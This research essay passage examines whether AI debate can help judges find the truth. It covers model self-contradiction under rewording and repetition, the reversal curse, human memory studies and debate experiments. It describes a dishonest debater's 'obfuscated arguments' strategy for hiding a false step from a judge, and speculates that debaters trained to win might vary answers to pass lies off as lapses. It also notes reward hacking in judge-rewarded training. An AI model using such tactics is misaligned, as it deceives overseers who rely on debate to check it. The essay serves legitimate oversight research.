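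GPT-4.1-mini's grades stayed the same when questions were reworded for 52% of questions on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and 88% on SimpleQA. But the model answered only about 16% of SimpleQA questions correctly in the tests by Faghih and colleagues, so most of the stable SimpleQA questions are probably ones it always gets wrong.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that average accuracy is fairly stable but that a sizeable minority of individual answers change. For GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, Faghih and colleagues found conflicting labels on 18% of questions. Hua and colleagues, who used only two labels and a small sample, found them on 12%. The papers also tested different changes. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question, so their result is little evidence of what happens when an opponent rewords the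 question.

### The null result in WikiProfile

Calderon and colleagues reworded the questions and found no effect on recall. Every recall question in WikiProfile has one version that stays close to the source and one in a more conversational style. For example, the first version of a question about the band Love and Money asks for "the name of the band that was formed by bassist Bobby Paterson" and his colleagues. The second is "Which band was formed by Bobby Paterson with three guys from Friends Again?"

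Calderon and colleagues compared the two styles for 13 models, with and without thinking, on four kinds of question: direct and reverse, each in open and multiple-choice form. With 104 statistical tests, a few will look significant by chance, so they corrected for this, and no test remained significant.

The WikiProfile comparison covers a narrow kind of rewording, since the conversational version keeps the names, the direction of the question and almost all of the clues. An opponent in a debate could leave out Friends Again, describe Paterson without naming him or ask about the band's origins in Glasgow. The comparison does not test these changes, which would alter the information the debater has to work from.

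The correction is also strict. A difference in any one of the 104 tests counts as significant only if the probability of getting one that large by chance is below about 0.0001. With 2,150 facts and a pass rate near 80%, the styles must differ by at least roughly five percentage points, assuming the test treats the two sets of results as independent, so smaller differences could have been missed.

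More importantly, the tests compare how often models succeed with each style, not whether they succeed on the same facts. Suppose a model passes 800 of 1,000 questions in each style. It could be passing the same 800 both times, or it could pass 700 in both styles, 100 only in the first, and 100 only in the second. In the second case, rewording has changed the result for 200 facts, even though the totals are the same. A test that pairs the results for each fact can also miss this if it only checks whether losses outnumber gains.

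WikiProfile's majority rule over eight answers removes much of the random variation. That suits measuring what a model knows, but a debater under cross-examination may get only one attempt.

### Variation without rewording

Models can contradict themselves even when the question stays the same. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) covers 270 prompts that users had sent to chatbots, each run ten times on recent models. GPT-5.5 answered 97.0% of the prompts consistently and Claude 4.7 answered 92.2% consistently. The standard was lenient, because a prompt counted as consistent if its ten responses were on balance more likely to support than to contradict one another.

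In one case, the question was whether HTTPS makes a website safe. In one run, Claude 4.7 answered that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and the identity of the domain, and in another it answered that HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Both responses scored at least 9 for quality. A cross-examiner could present them as a contradiction, although nothing suggests that either was a lie.

An experiment has to repeat each wording many times to measure how much rewording adds to this variation. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) does this with 15 questions about bird flu, each in five versions with 30 runs per version. Both models were highly consistent. On 13 of the 15 questions, GPT-5 scored higher for consistency between versions than for consistency between runs of one version. One would expect the opposite if wording were the main source of variation.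 Fifteen questions on one widely discussed subject are too few to show whether this holds for obscure facts, and two responses can be similar overall but disagree on the one detail that decides a debate.

### Giving an answer and then rejecting it

A cross-examiner can also ask a copy of the debater to confirm what the debater has already said. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, then answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, measured how often models contradict themselves in this way.

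For factual questions, Li and colleagues had the model write one correct and one misleading answer, then choose the correct one from the pair, shown in random order. A model that always chose the first option would score about 50%. If they had only asked the model whether its own answer was right, a model that always said yes would have got a perfect score.

On factual questions, GPT-4 had to choose between the answer it had earlier given as correct and a wrong answer it had made up itself. It chose the first 95.3% of the time. Its average over five kinds of task was only 75.8%, because it did badly at tasks such as planning an arithmetic problem. So it rarely rejected its own factual answers in this test, but an opponent in a debate might offer a more tempting wrong answer.

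Li and colleagues also reduced the inconsistency by training Alpaca-30B, a smaller model, only on cases where its answer and its check agreed. Its consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and its answers and checks also became more accurate, although the researchers never told it which answers were right. Such training would protect an honest debater from false contradictions, but it might equally help a debater stick to a false claim.

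*RankAlign* (2025) tests many possible answers to a question, not only the one the model gives. It measures the correlation between how readily a model produces each answer and how readily it accepts that answer. For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was 0.76 on questions such as whether a poodle is a mammal. A model can therefore confirm the answer it gave but rank other candidates differently when it writes and when it checks.

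*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) compared how well newer open models state facts and how well they check them. The researchers first trained the models on invented facts. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it, and further training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition. When the researchers trained the models on a new answer to a fact, the models stated the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

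The researchers then tested GPT-5.4 on real facts, including the scores of basketball games from around 2013. With low reasoning effort, it could state the right score 50% of the time. When given a score to check, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If the two checks are independent, it accepts both scores in about 10% of cases (0.80 × 0.12). In those cases, a cross-examiner who asked one copy to confirm the true score and another to confirm a false one would get a yes from both. The researchers supplied the scores to be checked, so the experiment does not show how often GPT-5.4 would reject its own answer.

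More reasoning didn't meaningfully improve the model's ability to state these scores, whereas thinking produced large gains on WikiProfile. One possible reason for the difference is that few related facts would lead a model to the score of a particular game. More reasoning also made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong scores.

### False contradictions in cross-examination

Suppose the honest debater says "Oasis", and the opponent asks a separate copy of the model which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. The copy has not read the debate, cannot recall the name and guesses "the Smiths". The judge sees the same model give two incompatible answers, even though it did not lie either time.

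Small error rates add up over a long debate. If an honest copy repeats the debater's answer 95% of the time, and the opponent asks about ten claims, the chance of at least one contradiction is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This assumes that the errors are independent and that the opponent picks claims at random. A clever opponent would find contradictions more often by picking obscure facts and reversed questions, where recall is weakest.

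The damage to the judge's reasoning can be large. Imagine that half of all debaters are lying and that cross-examination catches a liar in a contradiction 40% of the time. If honest debaters contradict themselves in 5% of cases, a contradiction means an 89% chance that the debater is lying. If honest debaters do so in 30% of cases, the chance is only 57%, barely better than before the judge heard the contradiction. (These rates are invented. No study appears to have measured them in debates.)

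A related design would measure how often copies fail in this way. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) describes a test in which a model gets the same factual question on its own and as part of a longer query. Similarly, a debater might state a fact in a speech and then face a short question about it. The test's score, like the labels used by Faghih and colleagues, treats two different wrong answers as consistent, so a version for debate would have to compare the answers themselves.

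### Telling a lapse from a lie

Because a model is easy to copy, a judge can ask the same question many times. The pattern of the answers can help to explain a contradiction:

- If copies give varying answers to one wording, the model is unsure, and a single mismatch is weak evidence of lying.
- If each wording gets a stable answer but the answers differ between wordings, the model's recall probably depends on the wording.
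- If copies outside the debate say "Oasis" in nearly every run and every wording, but the debater said "the Smiths", forgetting is a poor explanation.

Even the last pattern doesn't prove that the debater was trying to win, because the opponent's false statements may have misled it. The judge could check by showing the transcript to fresh copies of the model that have no side to defend. If they also say "the Smiths", the transcript is a more likely cause of the answer than an attempt to win.

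*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compares several ways of questioning a model, inspired by courtroom cross-examination. The paper's own method puts a harmless sentence on the same topic before the question and measures how much the answers shift. For example, the prompt says that artists may release an EP in any year of their career, then asks which EP Rosalía released in 2019.

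They scored each method by how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer looks more consistent than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On SimpleQA, averaged over 16 models, the results were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Asking the model how confident it is | 0.490 |
| Rewording the question | 0.773 |
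| Repeating the same question | 0.792 |
| Adding a harmless sentence | 0.823 |

Repeating the question did slightly better than rewording it on all six question sets tested. Repetition is also simpler, because it carries no risk of changing the meaning. Asking the question in several wordings would still be useful for finding answers that depend on the wording, which repetition alone cannot reveal.

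But these scores measure correctness in models that had no particular reason to lie. A debater that tells the same lie in every context would look as consistent as the baseline that always gave the most common answer. A debater trained to win might even learn to vary its answers so that its lies look like lapses in recall. Repeated questioning can therefore protect honest debaters from some false accusations, but it cannot show that a debater isn't lying.

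The cost depends on how many claims the judge checks. Wu and colleagues used 60 answers for each question, 30 to the original question and 30 with added sentences. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of a full WikiProfile test, which takes 344,000 short answers, at about $500 for a frontier model, or around a seventh of a cent per answer. At that price, 60 answers cost about 9 cents, and checking 20 claims in a debate costs about $1.75. That is very little for one important decision, but checking a million training debates would cost about $1.75 million. Answers that require a copy to read a long transcript would cost more.

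Sampling eight answers per question, as in WikiProfile, would take less compute than sampling 30 but would be less precise. Eight answers are enough to estimate a model's average over thousands of facts, but for a single claim that a model gets right 70% of the time, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with eight answers and 8 points with 30.

When copies disagree, the judge could also ask further copies to check each answer. On the basketball scores, GPT-5.4 would accept only the right score in about 70% of cases and only the wrong one in 2.4%. In the rest it would accept both or neither, leaving the contradiction unresolved. Researchers made up the wrong scores used for these figures, and an opponent might find more convincing ones.

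An honest debater could use rewording too, by rephrasing a question for itself before it answers. Faghih and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, and the share of right answers rose for six of seven models. The gains were small. GPT-4.1, for example, went from 39.4% to 41.8%. For some models, wrong answers rose far more than right ones. Qwen3-8B's right answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0% and its wrong answers from 48.3% to 76.3%, because it attempted many questions it had previously declined. A debater that behaved like Qwen3-8B would recall a few more facts but make many more false claims for its opponent to attack.

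## How people, including experts, recall what they know

Whether human stand-ins make debate look too good depends partly on how well people recall what they know. Somebody who knows where Oasis first played may not be able to say which famous band started at the Boardwalk. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether people can reverse what they remember in this way, and their experiments suggest that people reverse some kinds of memory easily and others badly.

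### People and models learning the same facts

People and models usually learn from different material, which makes their memories hard to compare. Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, avoided this problem by teaching people and models the same invented ranking of how well five famous Americans (Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy) played chess.

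Participants never saw the ranking itself, only statements about neighbours in it, such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein". They answered true or false and found out whether they were right. The two names in a pair always appeared in the same order during training, so if one statement named Lincoln before Einstein, none named Einstein before Lincoln.

Participants worked through the eight statements 20 times, with arithmetic questions in between. They then judged 40 statements, twice each, without feedback. Eight of the 40 came from the training, and eight were about the same pairs with the names reversed. The other 24 compared people who were not neighbours, so participants had to combine facts.

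Han and McClelland recruited 72 people and kept the 54 who got at least 80% right in the last four rounds of training. They also fine-tuned three open models, each with 67 or 70 billion parameters, on the same statements. By the end of training, these 54 people were right about 97% of the time and the models 100%.

People averaged 90% on the test when their ranking put Einstein above Presley, as most people would expect, and 86% when it put Presley above Einstein. The models averaged 79% and 73%, respectively. The models scored at chance on reversed statements, while people did well on every type. The averages understate this difference because only a fifth of the test statements were reversed.

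People's memories were far from perfect, though. Guessing gives 50% on a true-or-false test, so somebody who knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 90%. If people guessed whenever they couldn't work out an answer, they failed to work out a fifth to just over a quarter of the answers, minutes after going through the facts 20 times.

The experiment also bears on the claim by Calderon and colleagues that models learn a fact in both directions and only fail to recall it in reverse. Han and McClelland's test is closer to recognition than to recall, because each statement contains both names. Their models had definitely seen only one order and still failed, which is evidence that the reverse link was missing, at least after fine-tuning. But the models had to answer immediately, so they could not work through the forward question first.

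### Sorting the facts while learning them

After the test, Han and McClelland asked participants to write down the ranking and say how much they had kept it in mind during the test. Of the 54 participants, 37 answered "quite a bit" or "a great deal". These *rankers* had combined the separate statements into one ordered list without being told to.

Rankers scored about ten percentage points higher than the others, and their biggest advantage was on statements that required chaining. They also judged reversed statements about as quickly as statements from the training, while people who had remembered the statements separately took noticeably longer over the reversed ones. These people could usually reverse a fact, but when asked, they had to do some work that the rankers had done in advance.

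An ordered list helps because someone who remembers "Lincoln, Einstein, Roosevelt" can answer a question whichever name it mentions first. An expert on British music might similarly have a mental map of Manchester's venues with bands attached to each, which would make the Boardwalk question no harder than the Oasis question. Both this and the idea that ranking caused the higher scores are inferences. The groups are based on people's own reports, and those with better memories may have found it easier to build a ranking.

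Han and McClelland also put the training statements and their answers in the models' context instead of fine-tuning on them. The models then passed 90% on the training statements within two rounds, while people took about ten. The models still did worse than people on the test, even when they could reason step by step. They had particular trouble with chains of facts when Presley ranked above Einstein.

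One model, Llama 3.1 70B, became almost perfect when the researchers wrote the ranking out for it on a single line. It also did much better when they gave it only the statements relevant to each question, though it then needed more reasoning for longer chains. The model could use an organised summary very well but did not produce one for itself.

This suggests that having AI debaters write organised notes on the subject before the debate could be an easy way to help them. The notes could only include facts that the debater recalls while writing them.

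### How far the comparison can be trusted

Leaving out the slow learners favours the humans in this comparison. If the 18 excluded people had guessed on every test statement, the average for all 72 would have been about 79%, against 76% for the models. That assumption is pessimistic, since most of them had probably learned something. The exclusions also matter less for debate than for psychology, because anyone running a debate experiment would choose debaters who know their subject.

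The difference in time matters more, because people could take as long as they liked over each statement, while the fine-tuned models gave a one-word answer without thinking. On WikiProfile, the benchmark described earlier, thinking almost closed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions. The models here also date from 2024, so a fairer comparison would fine-tune a recent reasoning model and let it think. Even then, a short fine-tuning run is a poor imitation of how a model learns most of its facts.

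Han and McClelland also conclude that prior expectations influence people less than models, but their results support this only weakly. Putting Presley above Einstein lowered people's scores by 4.6 percentage points and the fine-tuned models' scores by 5.8. Only the models' drop is statistically significant, but there were 180 fine-tuning runs and only 54 people.

### Remembering pairs in both directions

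Much of the older research uses pairs of unrelated words. People study a pair such as "baker – mountain", then later see one word and have to recall the other. *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (Kahana, 2002) reviews several decades of such experiments. When both words come from the same pool of common words, people usually recall the second word from the first about as often as the first from the second. In one series of experiments from the 1960s, this held whether people saw a pair once or three times, and however long they waited before the test.

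Equal average recall in both directions doesn't prove that there is a single link between the words. Suppose you recall 60 pairs out of 100 in each direction. If each pair has one link that works both ways, the same 60 pairs will succeed in both tests. If each pair has two independent links, you would expect only 36 pairs to succeed in both tests, 24 only forwards, 24 only backwards, and 16 in neither.

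Kahana therefore tested the same pairs twice, once in each direction. The correlation between the two results was close to 1, and so was the correlation between two tests in the same direction. Caplan (2006) likewise says that forward and backward accuracy are correlated almost as highly as accuracy on two forward tests.

The competing theories are easy to state with a small model of memory that Kahana analyses. Each word is a vector, and the memory is a grid of numbers, W. Studying a pair with vectors a and b adds this to the grid:

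γ₁ · b aᵀ + γ₂ · a bᵀ

Here γ₁ is the strength of the forward link and γ₂ is the strength of the backward link. To recall something, you multiply the grid by the vector of the cue. If the vectors have length 1 and do not overlap, then

- W a = γ₁ b, so the first word brings back the second
- W b = γ₂ a, so the second word brings back the first.

When γ₂ = 0, the second word does not bring back the first, as in the earlier toy model of Oasis and the Boardwalk. In the theory of *associative symmetry*, γ₁ and γ₂ are equal for every pair, while in the theory of *independent associations* they can vary separately. With unrelated words, people behave as though the two strengths are nearly equal, but the language models in the reversal experiments behave as though γ₂ is close to zero.

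### When people have trouble going backwards

In other kinds of task, people do recall more easily in one direction. Most people recite the alphabet far more easily forwards than backwards. Kahana notes that when people recall a list of words in any order, the next word they produce is about twice as likely to be the one that followed the last word on the list as the one that preceded it. In *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, Kahana and Caplan (2002) found that recall is better forwards even for lists of three words.

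Practice can also make recall faster in one direction than in the other. In a 1970 experiment that Kahana describes, people learned a set of word pairs thoroughly and then practised them 15 times in the forward direction. Their answers got faster over the first five or six rounds. When the test switched to the backward direction, they slowed down almost to their original speed. Experts practise some directions much more than others, so a doctor who has gone from symptoms to diagnosis thousands of times might be slower to list the symptoms of a given disease, though the experiment did not test experts.

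In another 1970 experiment, people saw one pair of words a second and had to read them aloud, which left little time to rehearse them silently. Partway through learning, people tested forwards remembered more than people tested backwards. So the symmetry in other experiments might depend partly on what people do with a pair just after they see it.

Some words are better cues than others. People recall adjectives from nouns more reliably than nouns from adjectives, whichever word they studied first. A debater could have the same trouble with a vague cue such as "a club in Manchester", even if it stores the link well in both directions.

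We can learn only a limited amount about debate from the symmetry results, because facts are not pairs of unrelated words. The Psychonomic Society's *Why we don't serve "cheese and macaroni"* describes work by Popov and colleagues (2019) on words that belong together. In one experiment, 32 people learned pairs made up of a person and a place. Half the pairs made sense, such as "teacher – school", and half did not. The tests alternated between recalling the place from the person and the person from the place, and people saw the right answer after each attempt.

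With unrelated words, people got better from each test to the next. With related words, a forward or backward test improved only later tests in the same direction. People seem to keep separate forward and backward links for meaningful pairs, such as "Oasis – the Boardwalk".

Even if people store the two directions as separate links, those in this experiment learned to answer in both, whereas a model trained on one direction often cannot answer in the other. The finding mainly weakens the idea that separate storage distinguishes models from people. If people also store some facts twice, the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs of in models need not stop a model from recalling facts as well as a person.

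### Reversing a fact when it does not pay

It is harder to tell whether people reverse facts spontaneously or only because experimenters lead them to. Chartier and Fagot (2022) reviewed 37 studies and found that nearly all had either presented the two items together or used instructions that hinted at a two-way relationship. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, designed an experiment to avoid such hints.

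Participants saw a picture and had to choose which of two other pictures went with it. For example, a participant might learn to choose a striped pattern whenever they saw a certain odd-looking object. Later, they would see the striped pattern and have to choose between two objects, with the original object now the wrong answer. A participant who had automatically reversed what they learned would be tempted to choose it. Otherwise, this trial should be no harder than one where the wrong object had never been paired with the stripes.

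The table shows the results for two groups of 20 people who learned only one-way pairs of this kind. Guessing would give 50%.

| Experiment | Correct when reversing would mislead | Correct otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures on screen together | 54% | 71% |
| One-second gap between the pictures | 58% | 75% |

The difference appeared in 19 of the 20 people in the first group and 18 of the 20 in the second. People reversed what they had learned even though doing so lost them points and, in some cases, a bonus payment.

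Four pigeons in an earlier version of the task showed no such effect, and most attempts to find it in animals have failed. So learning systems do not automatically reverse the associations they learn, and language models are among many that don't. But Navarro and Wasserman's participants chose between two pictures on a screen, which required only recognition, while an honest debater would have to come up with the object unaided.

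### Names on the tip of the tongue

Most people have at some point described an actor's films in detail but been unable to recall the actor's name. Psychologists call this a *tip-of-the-tongue state*. The person knows the name, often remembers its first letter or rhythm, and would recognise it immediately. The Boardwalk question requires the same step from a description to a name, which people find difficult too.

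A person in this state at least knows there is something to look for. A human debater could tell the judge "there was another band, and I'll come back to it", then work through the possibilities while the opponent is talking. Models may be worse at noticing that a fact is missing, since Wu and colleagues found that models' stated confidence poorly predicted their accuracy on SimpleQA. Gekhman and colleagues found traces inside models of answers the models did not give, and these might help if a debater could learn to use them. It would take a separate experiment to test whether people's sense of being close to an answer would help them win a debate.

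### What changes with expertise

None of these experiments tested experts on their own subjects. Experts have usually seen an important fact in many forms, which helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models and probably helps people too. The best argument that experts recall facts easily is therefore based on their training, and doesn't depend on human memory being different from a model's.

Experts can also be poor at explaining what they do. A surgeon who has performed an operation hundreds of times may leave out steps when describing it, because those steps no longer require conscious thought. Researchers use *cognitive task analysis* to draw out this knowledge. They take the expert through the task step by step and ask what the expert looks for, what they decide at each point and what would make them change course. Researchers can then compare the answers with the expert's unaided description to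 see what it left out.

A surgeon who leaves a step out of such a description has failed to put a skill into words. We learn little from this about whether they could name the trial that discredited an older technique. The two problems need different help, since a reminder such as the name of the trial's author may bring back a fact at once, while describing a skill may take a long interview. An honest expert could lose a debate through either problem. If the argument depends on why a plan "looks wrong", the expert may be right but unable to give a reason that a lay judge can check.

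Experts also contradict themselves. A radiologist may read the same scan differently on two occasions. Researchers can measure this by mixing old cases in with new ones, after enough time for the expert to have forgotten the first answer. Without that delay, the expert can repeat the answer from memory, whether or not they would reach the same conclusion again. Experts can do the same in a debate that lasts only an afternoon, because they still remember what they said earlier.

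Human debaters look more consistent than they are because they can remember their earlier answers. A human expert would have to forget the whole debate to face the same test as a copied model under cross-examination. Comparing a person's consistency within one conversation with a model's consistency across copies would therefore favour the person, even if their underlying judgements were equally unstable.

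### Do people have a reversal curse?

Some researchers on language models assume that people who learn a fact in one direction can also recall it in the other. *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"* (2023), Berglund and colleagues' post announcing their results on the forum LessWrong, opens with a person who learns that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany and can then also answer "Who was the ninth Chancellor of Germany?" Golovneva and colleagues go further, writing that a child can learn the general rule from a few examples in both directions. Neither group tested people, so these claims about human memory are assumptions.

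Commenters on the LessWrong post disputed them. One predicted that people would show the same pattern as GPT-4 on questions about celebrities' parents, because we file the information under the celebrity. Another proposed testing this by asking one large group who Tom Cruise's mother is and a different group who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, since the first question would give away the answer to the second. That commenter offered no data. A separate post, *The "Reversal Curse": You Still Aren't Anthropomorphising Enough*, calls the effect normal and says people show it too.

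In the discussion, one of the paper's authors offered what they called a highly speculative guess, that people also learn in one direction. On this view, we overcome the problem by going over a fact as we learn it. Someone learning Spanish, for example, repeats "casa, house, casa, house" and so practises both directions. We forget most of what we read without such reflection, which hides the cases where we would have failed to reverse a fact.

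That guess fits several of the experiments. Forward recall was better than backward recall when people had little time to rehearse, and Han and McClelland's best participants were those who reorganised the facts as they went. The guess fits Kahana's correlations less well. If people built the two directions by separate rehearsal, some pairs should end up strong forwards and weak backwards, but hardly any did. The correlations would fit if rehearsal always strengthened both directions together, but that would be hard to distinguish from a single two-way link.

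People seem to be limited in similar ways to language models when they learn sequences or practise in one direction, as anyone can check by trying to recite a poem backwards. But they seem much better at recalling either item of a newly learned pair from the other. Nothing in the human research on pairs is as extreme as the near-total failures in Berglund and colleagues' main experiment.

How people learn to recall facts in both directions affects what developers could do about the gap in models. If people go over new facts both ways, a model could do something similar by rewriting its training text, much as reverse training already does. If people form a single two-way link in one step, closing the gap may require a different kind of model, such as Wang and Sun's designs, which give each concept one representation.

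### What a human stand-in would bring

The best-supported human advantage is that people reorganise facts while learning them. An expert has already organised their knowledge through years of use, and can probably recall a fact from several starting points. A model that has seen the fact in only one order may have to reach it indirectly during the debate. This advantage should be greatest for rare facts that the expert has studied closely, because training text is least likely to state rare facts in both orders.

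A stand-in also keeps one memory throughout the debate, which helps avoid contradictions that a copied model might make. Sensing that a name is missing may help too, though there is much less evidence for that.

None of this shows that an expert would recall more than a current model. Given time to think, GPT-5 can state about 93% of the facts it encodes when asked about them in the reverse direction. Han and McClelland's participants had learned eight statements about five people within the previous hour or so, and still got some answers wrong. To compare experts and models properly, researchers would have to check that both had learned the facts, then ask them the same questions in both directions.

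## Debate experiments with people and with models

An expert's memory can make debate look too good only if the experiment requires the debaters to remember something. Most debate experiments didn't, because the debaters could read the relevant text during the debate or the questions called for reasoning more than for facts.

### Physics puzzles

In 2019 a team at OpenAI ran debates between people about problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. One example in *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, another defended a worse one, and a judge chose between them.

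The debaters had no passage containing the answer, but they didn't have to recall much. The team picked problems that its debaters understood deeply and that depended on a few physical concepts. Debaters could also quote Wikipedia.

The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Early free-form debates did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions and exploited vague wording. For instance, the debater would switch between using "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone and using it to mean the ice and the air inside it. The team added rules against these tactics, including cross-examination, but then found a problem it could not fix.

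Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call it the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim, F. It picks another statement, A, that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, and neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater then supports each assertion with two more, built in a similar way. After five rounds, the bottom of the argument has 32 assertions, 31 of which are true.

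The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that each assertion has about a 3% chance of being the false one. A long honest argument also contains steps that nobody is completely sure of, so the judge cannot easily distinguish it from the flawed one. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build such a flawed argument for every physics problem they had been studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

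These debaters had not forgotten anything, so a reminder would not have helped them. Using human experts in these trials did not make debate look good.

### Stories that only the debaters can read

Many later experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues ran the first of these in 2022, with people debating for one or two turns, and found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, suggest this was partly because the judges could skim the passage themselves for 90 seconds and the debaters had to defend their claims against at most one rebuttal.

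Michael and colleagues ran longer debates at New York University with 19 people, who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team. The debaters could consult a science-fiction story of about 27,700 characters, but the judge could not see it. In each turn a debater wrote up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

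Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* made the same comparison with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one that scored as most persuasive. The table shows the share of verdicts that were right, with results from Michael and colleagues in the first two rows and from the later experiment in the last two.

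| Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 84% | 74% | near 50% |
| GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | near 50% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

In every row, the debaters had the decisive facts in front of them. The experiments tested whether debaters could find evidence in a text and use it well, and whether judges could follow the result. They say little about recall from weights, or about whether people recall better than models. (This is an inference from how the experiments worked.)

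Even with the story available, honest debaters missed evidence. Michael and colleagues examined the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict (apparently 24, judging by the percentages they report). In 11 of these, or 46%, the honest debater did not present important evidence when it was needed. The true number of lapses is probably higher, because honest debaters may also have missed evidence in debates they won.

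GPT-4 used the story much less effectively than people did. In each round of a human debate, the two sides together quoted an average of 362 new characters from the story, out of a possible 500. Two copies of GPT-4 quoted 127 new characters, and 35% of what they quoted was a repeat, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated GPT-4 as worse at responding to its opponent. So the human stand-ins had an advantage over GPT-4, but it came from skill in using a text.

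People were also better liars than GPT-4. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer convinced judges 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Irving and Askell had worried that people would lie too badly for human trials to be informative, but that worry looks misplaced, at least for these skilled debaters.

Michael and colleagues softened the original debate rule that a judge should always vote against a debater caught in a lie. Honest debaters sometimes misread the story and said something false. A debater working from memory would probably make more such mistakes, so a strict rule would penalise honest debaters more often.

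The stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 was probably trained on them. Yet in the later experiment's no-text baseline, language-model judges got only 48% of the two-option questions right, compared with 92.5% when they had the text. A debater without the text would probably be in the same position, with almost nothing to argue from. The scores don't show whether the models had never stored the details or had stored them but could not recall them. The questions are also deliberately hard, with tempting wrong answers, so a little knowledge of the story might not have raised the scores.

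*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate after debaters trained against copies of themselves, although an earlier attempt at training had produced no significant gain. The task was again reading comprehension, so the gain shows that the debaters had learned to use a text better.

### Questions with no passage

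Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four language models as judges. On three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. Five sets were *closed*, meaning nobody had an article, and the last combined text with images.

With an article, debate beat an unaided judge for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. On the closed sets the results were much less impressive:

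- GPT-3.5 did significantly better with debate than alone (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemma 7B did worse with debate than alone.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, also did worse.

Only three of the five "closed" sets require debaters to recall facts. These cover college subjects, common misconceptions and very hard science. The other two consist of mathematics and logic problems, where the question itself contains what the debater needs. An average over all five is therefore a poor measure of what happens when debaters rely on memory.

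The science questions, from GPQA, are more useful because Kenton and colleagues used them both with and without an article, which allows a comparison on the same subject. But with an article, the debater no longer has to remember the facts, and the judge also gets verified quotations. If accuracy drops without the article, either change could be responsible. To isolate recall, researchers would need a third version in which the debaters can read the article but cannot show the judge verified quotations.

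*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate's advantage over consultancy on QuALITY shrinks when the judge can see the passage. This suggests that part of the gain comes from debaters finding evidence for the judge. If so, the experiments with the most encouraging results measured a benefit that depends on having a source text.

Some of the most positive recent results come from tasks that need little factual recall. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics when the judge was capable enough. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes training models on mathematics with rewards from a language-model judge. When a single model was trained this way, its answers improved at first and then got worse, while its rewards kept rising. Debate training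 reduced this problem. These results are valuable for debate in general, but a debater can often find an error in a proof by working through it, without recalling any particular fact.

### A factual test with current models

An experiment from October 2026 comes closest to debate from memory. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. The debaters had no source text that the judge lacked, and each made three short speeches.

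One topic was supersonic aircraft. A judge who believes they never existed might have to decide whether US policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research or restricted an existing market. The honest debater could make its case by citing Concorde, but it would have to remember Concorde to do so.

The researchers recorded what the human judges believed before each debate, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the share of judges who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy made little difference, with 51.3% correct before and 48.8% after. When the question after the debate concerned a different part of the same topic, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was not significant.

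So debate can help human judges even when the debaters have no text to quote, but the effect is uncertain. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. With that many people, the margin of error on the final 57.6% is about ten percentage points, so the judges may have done little better than guessing. And because they began below 50%, they would have gained almost nine points on average by guessing at random.

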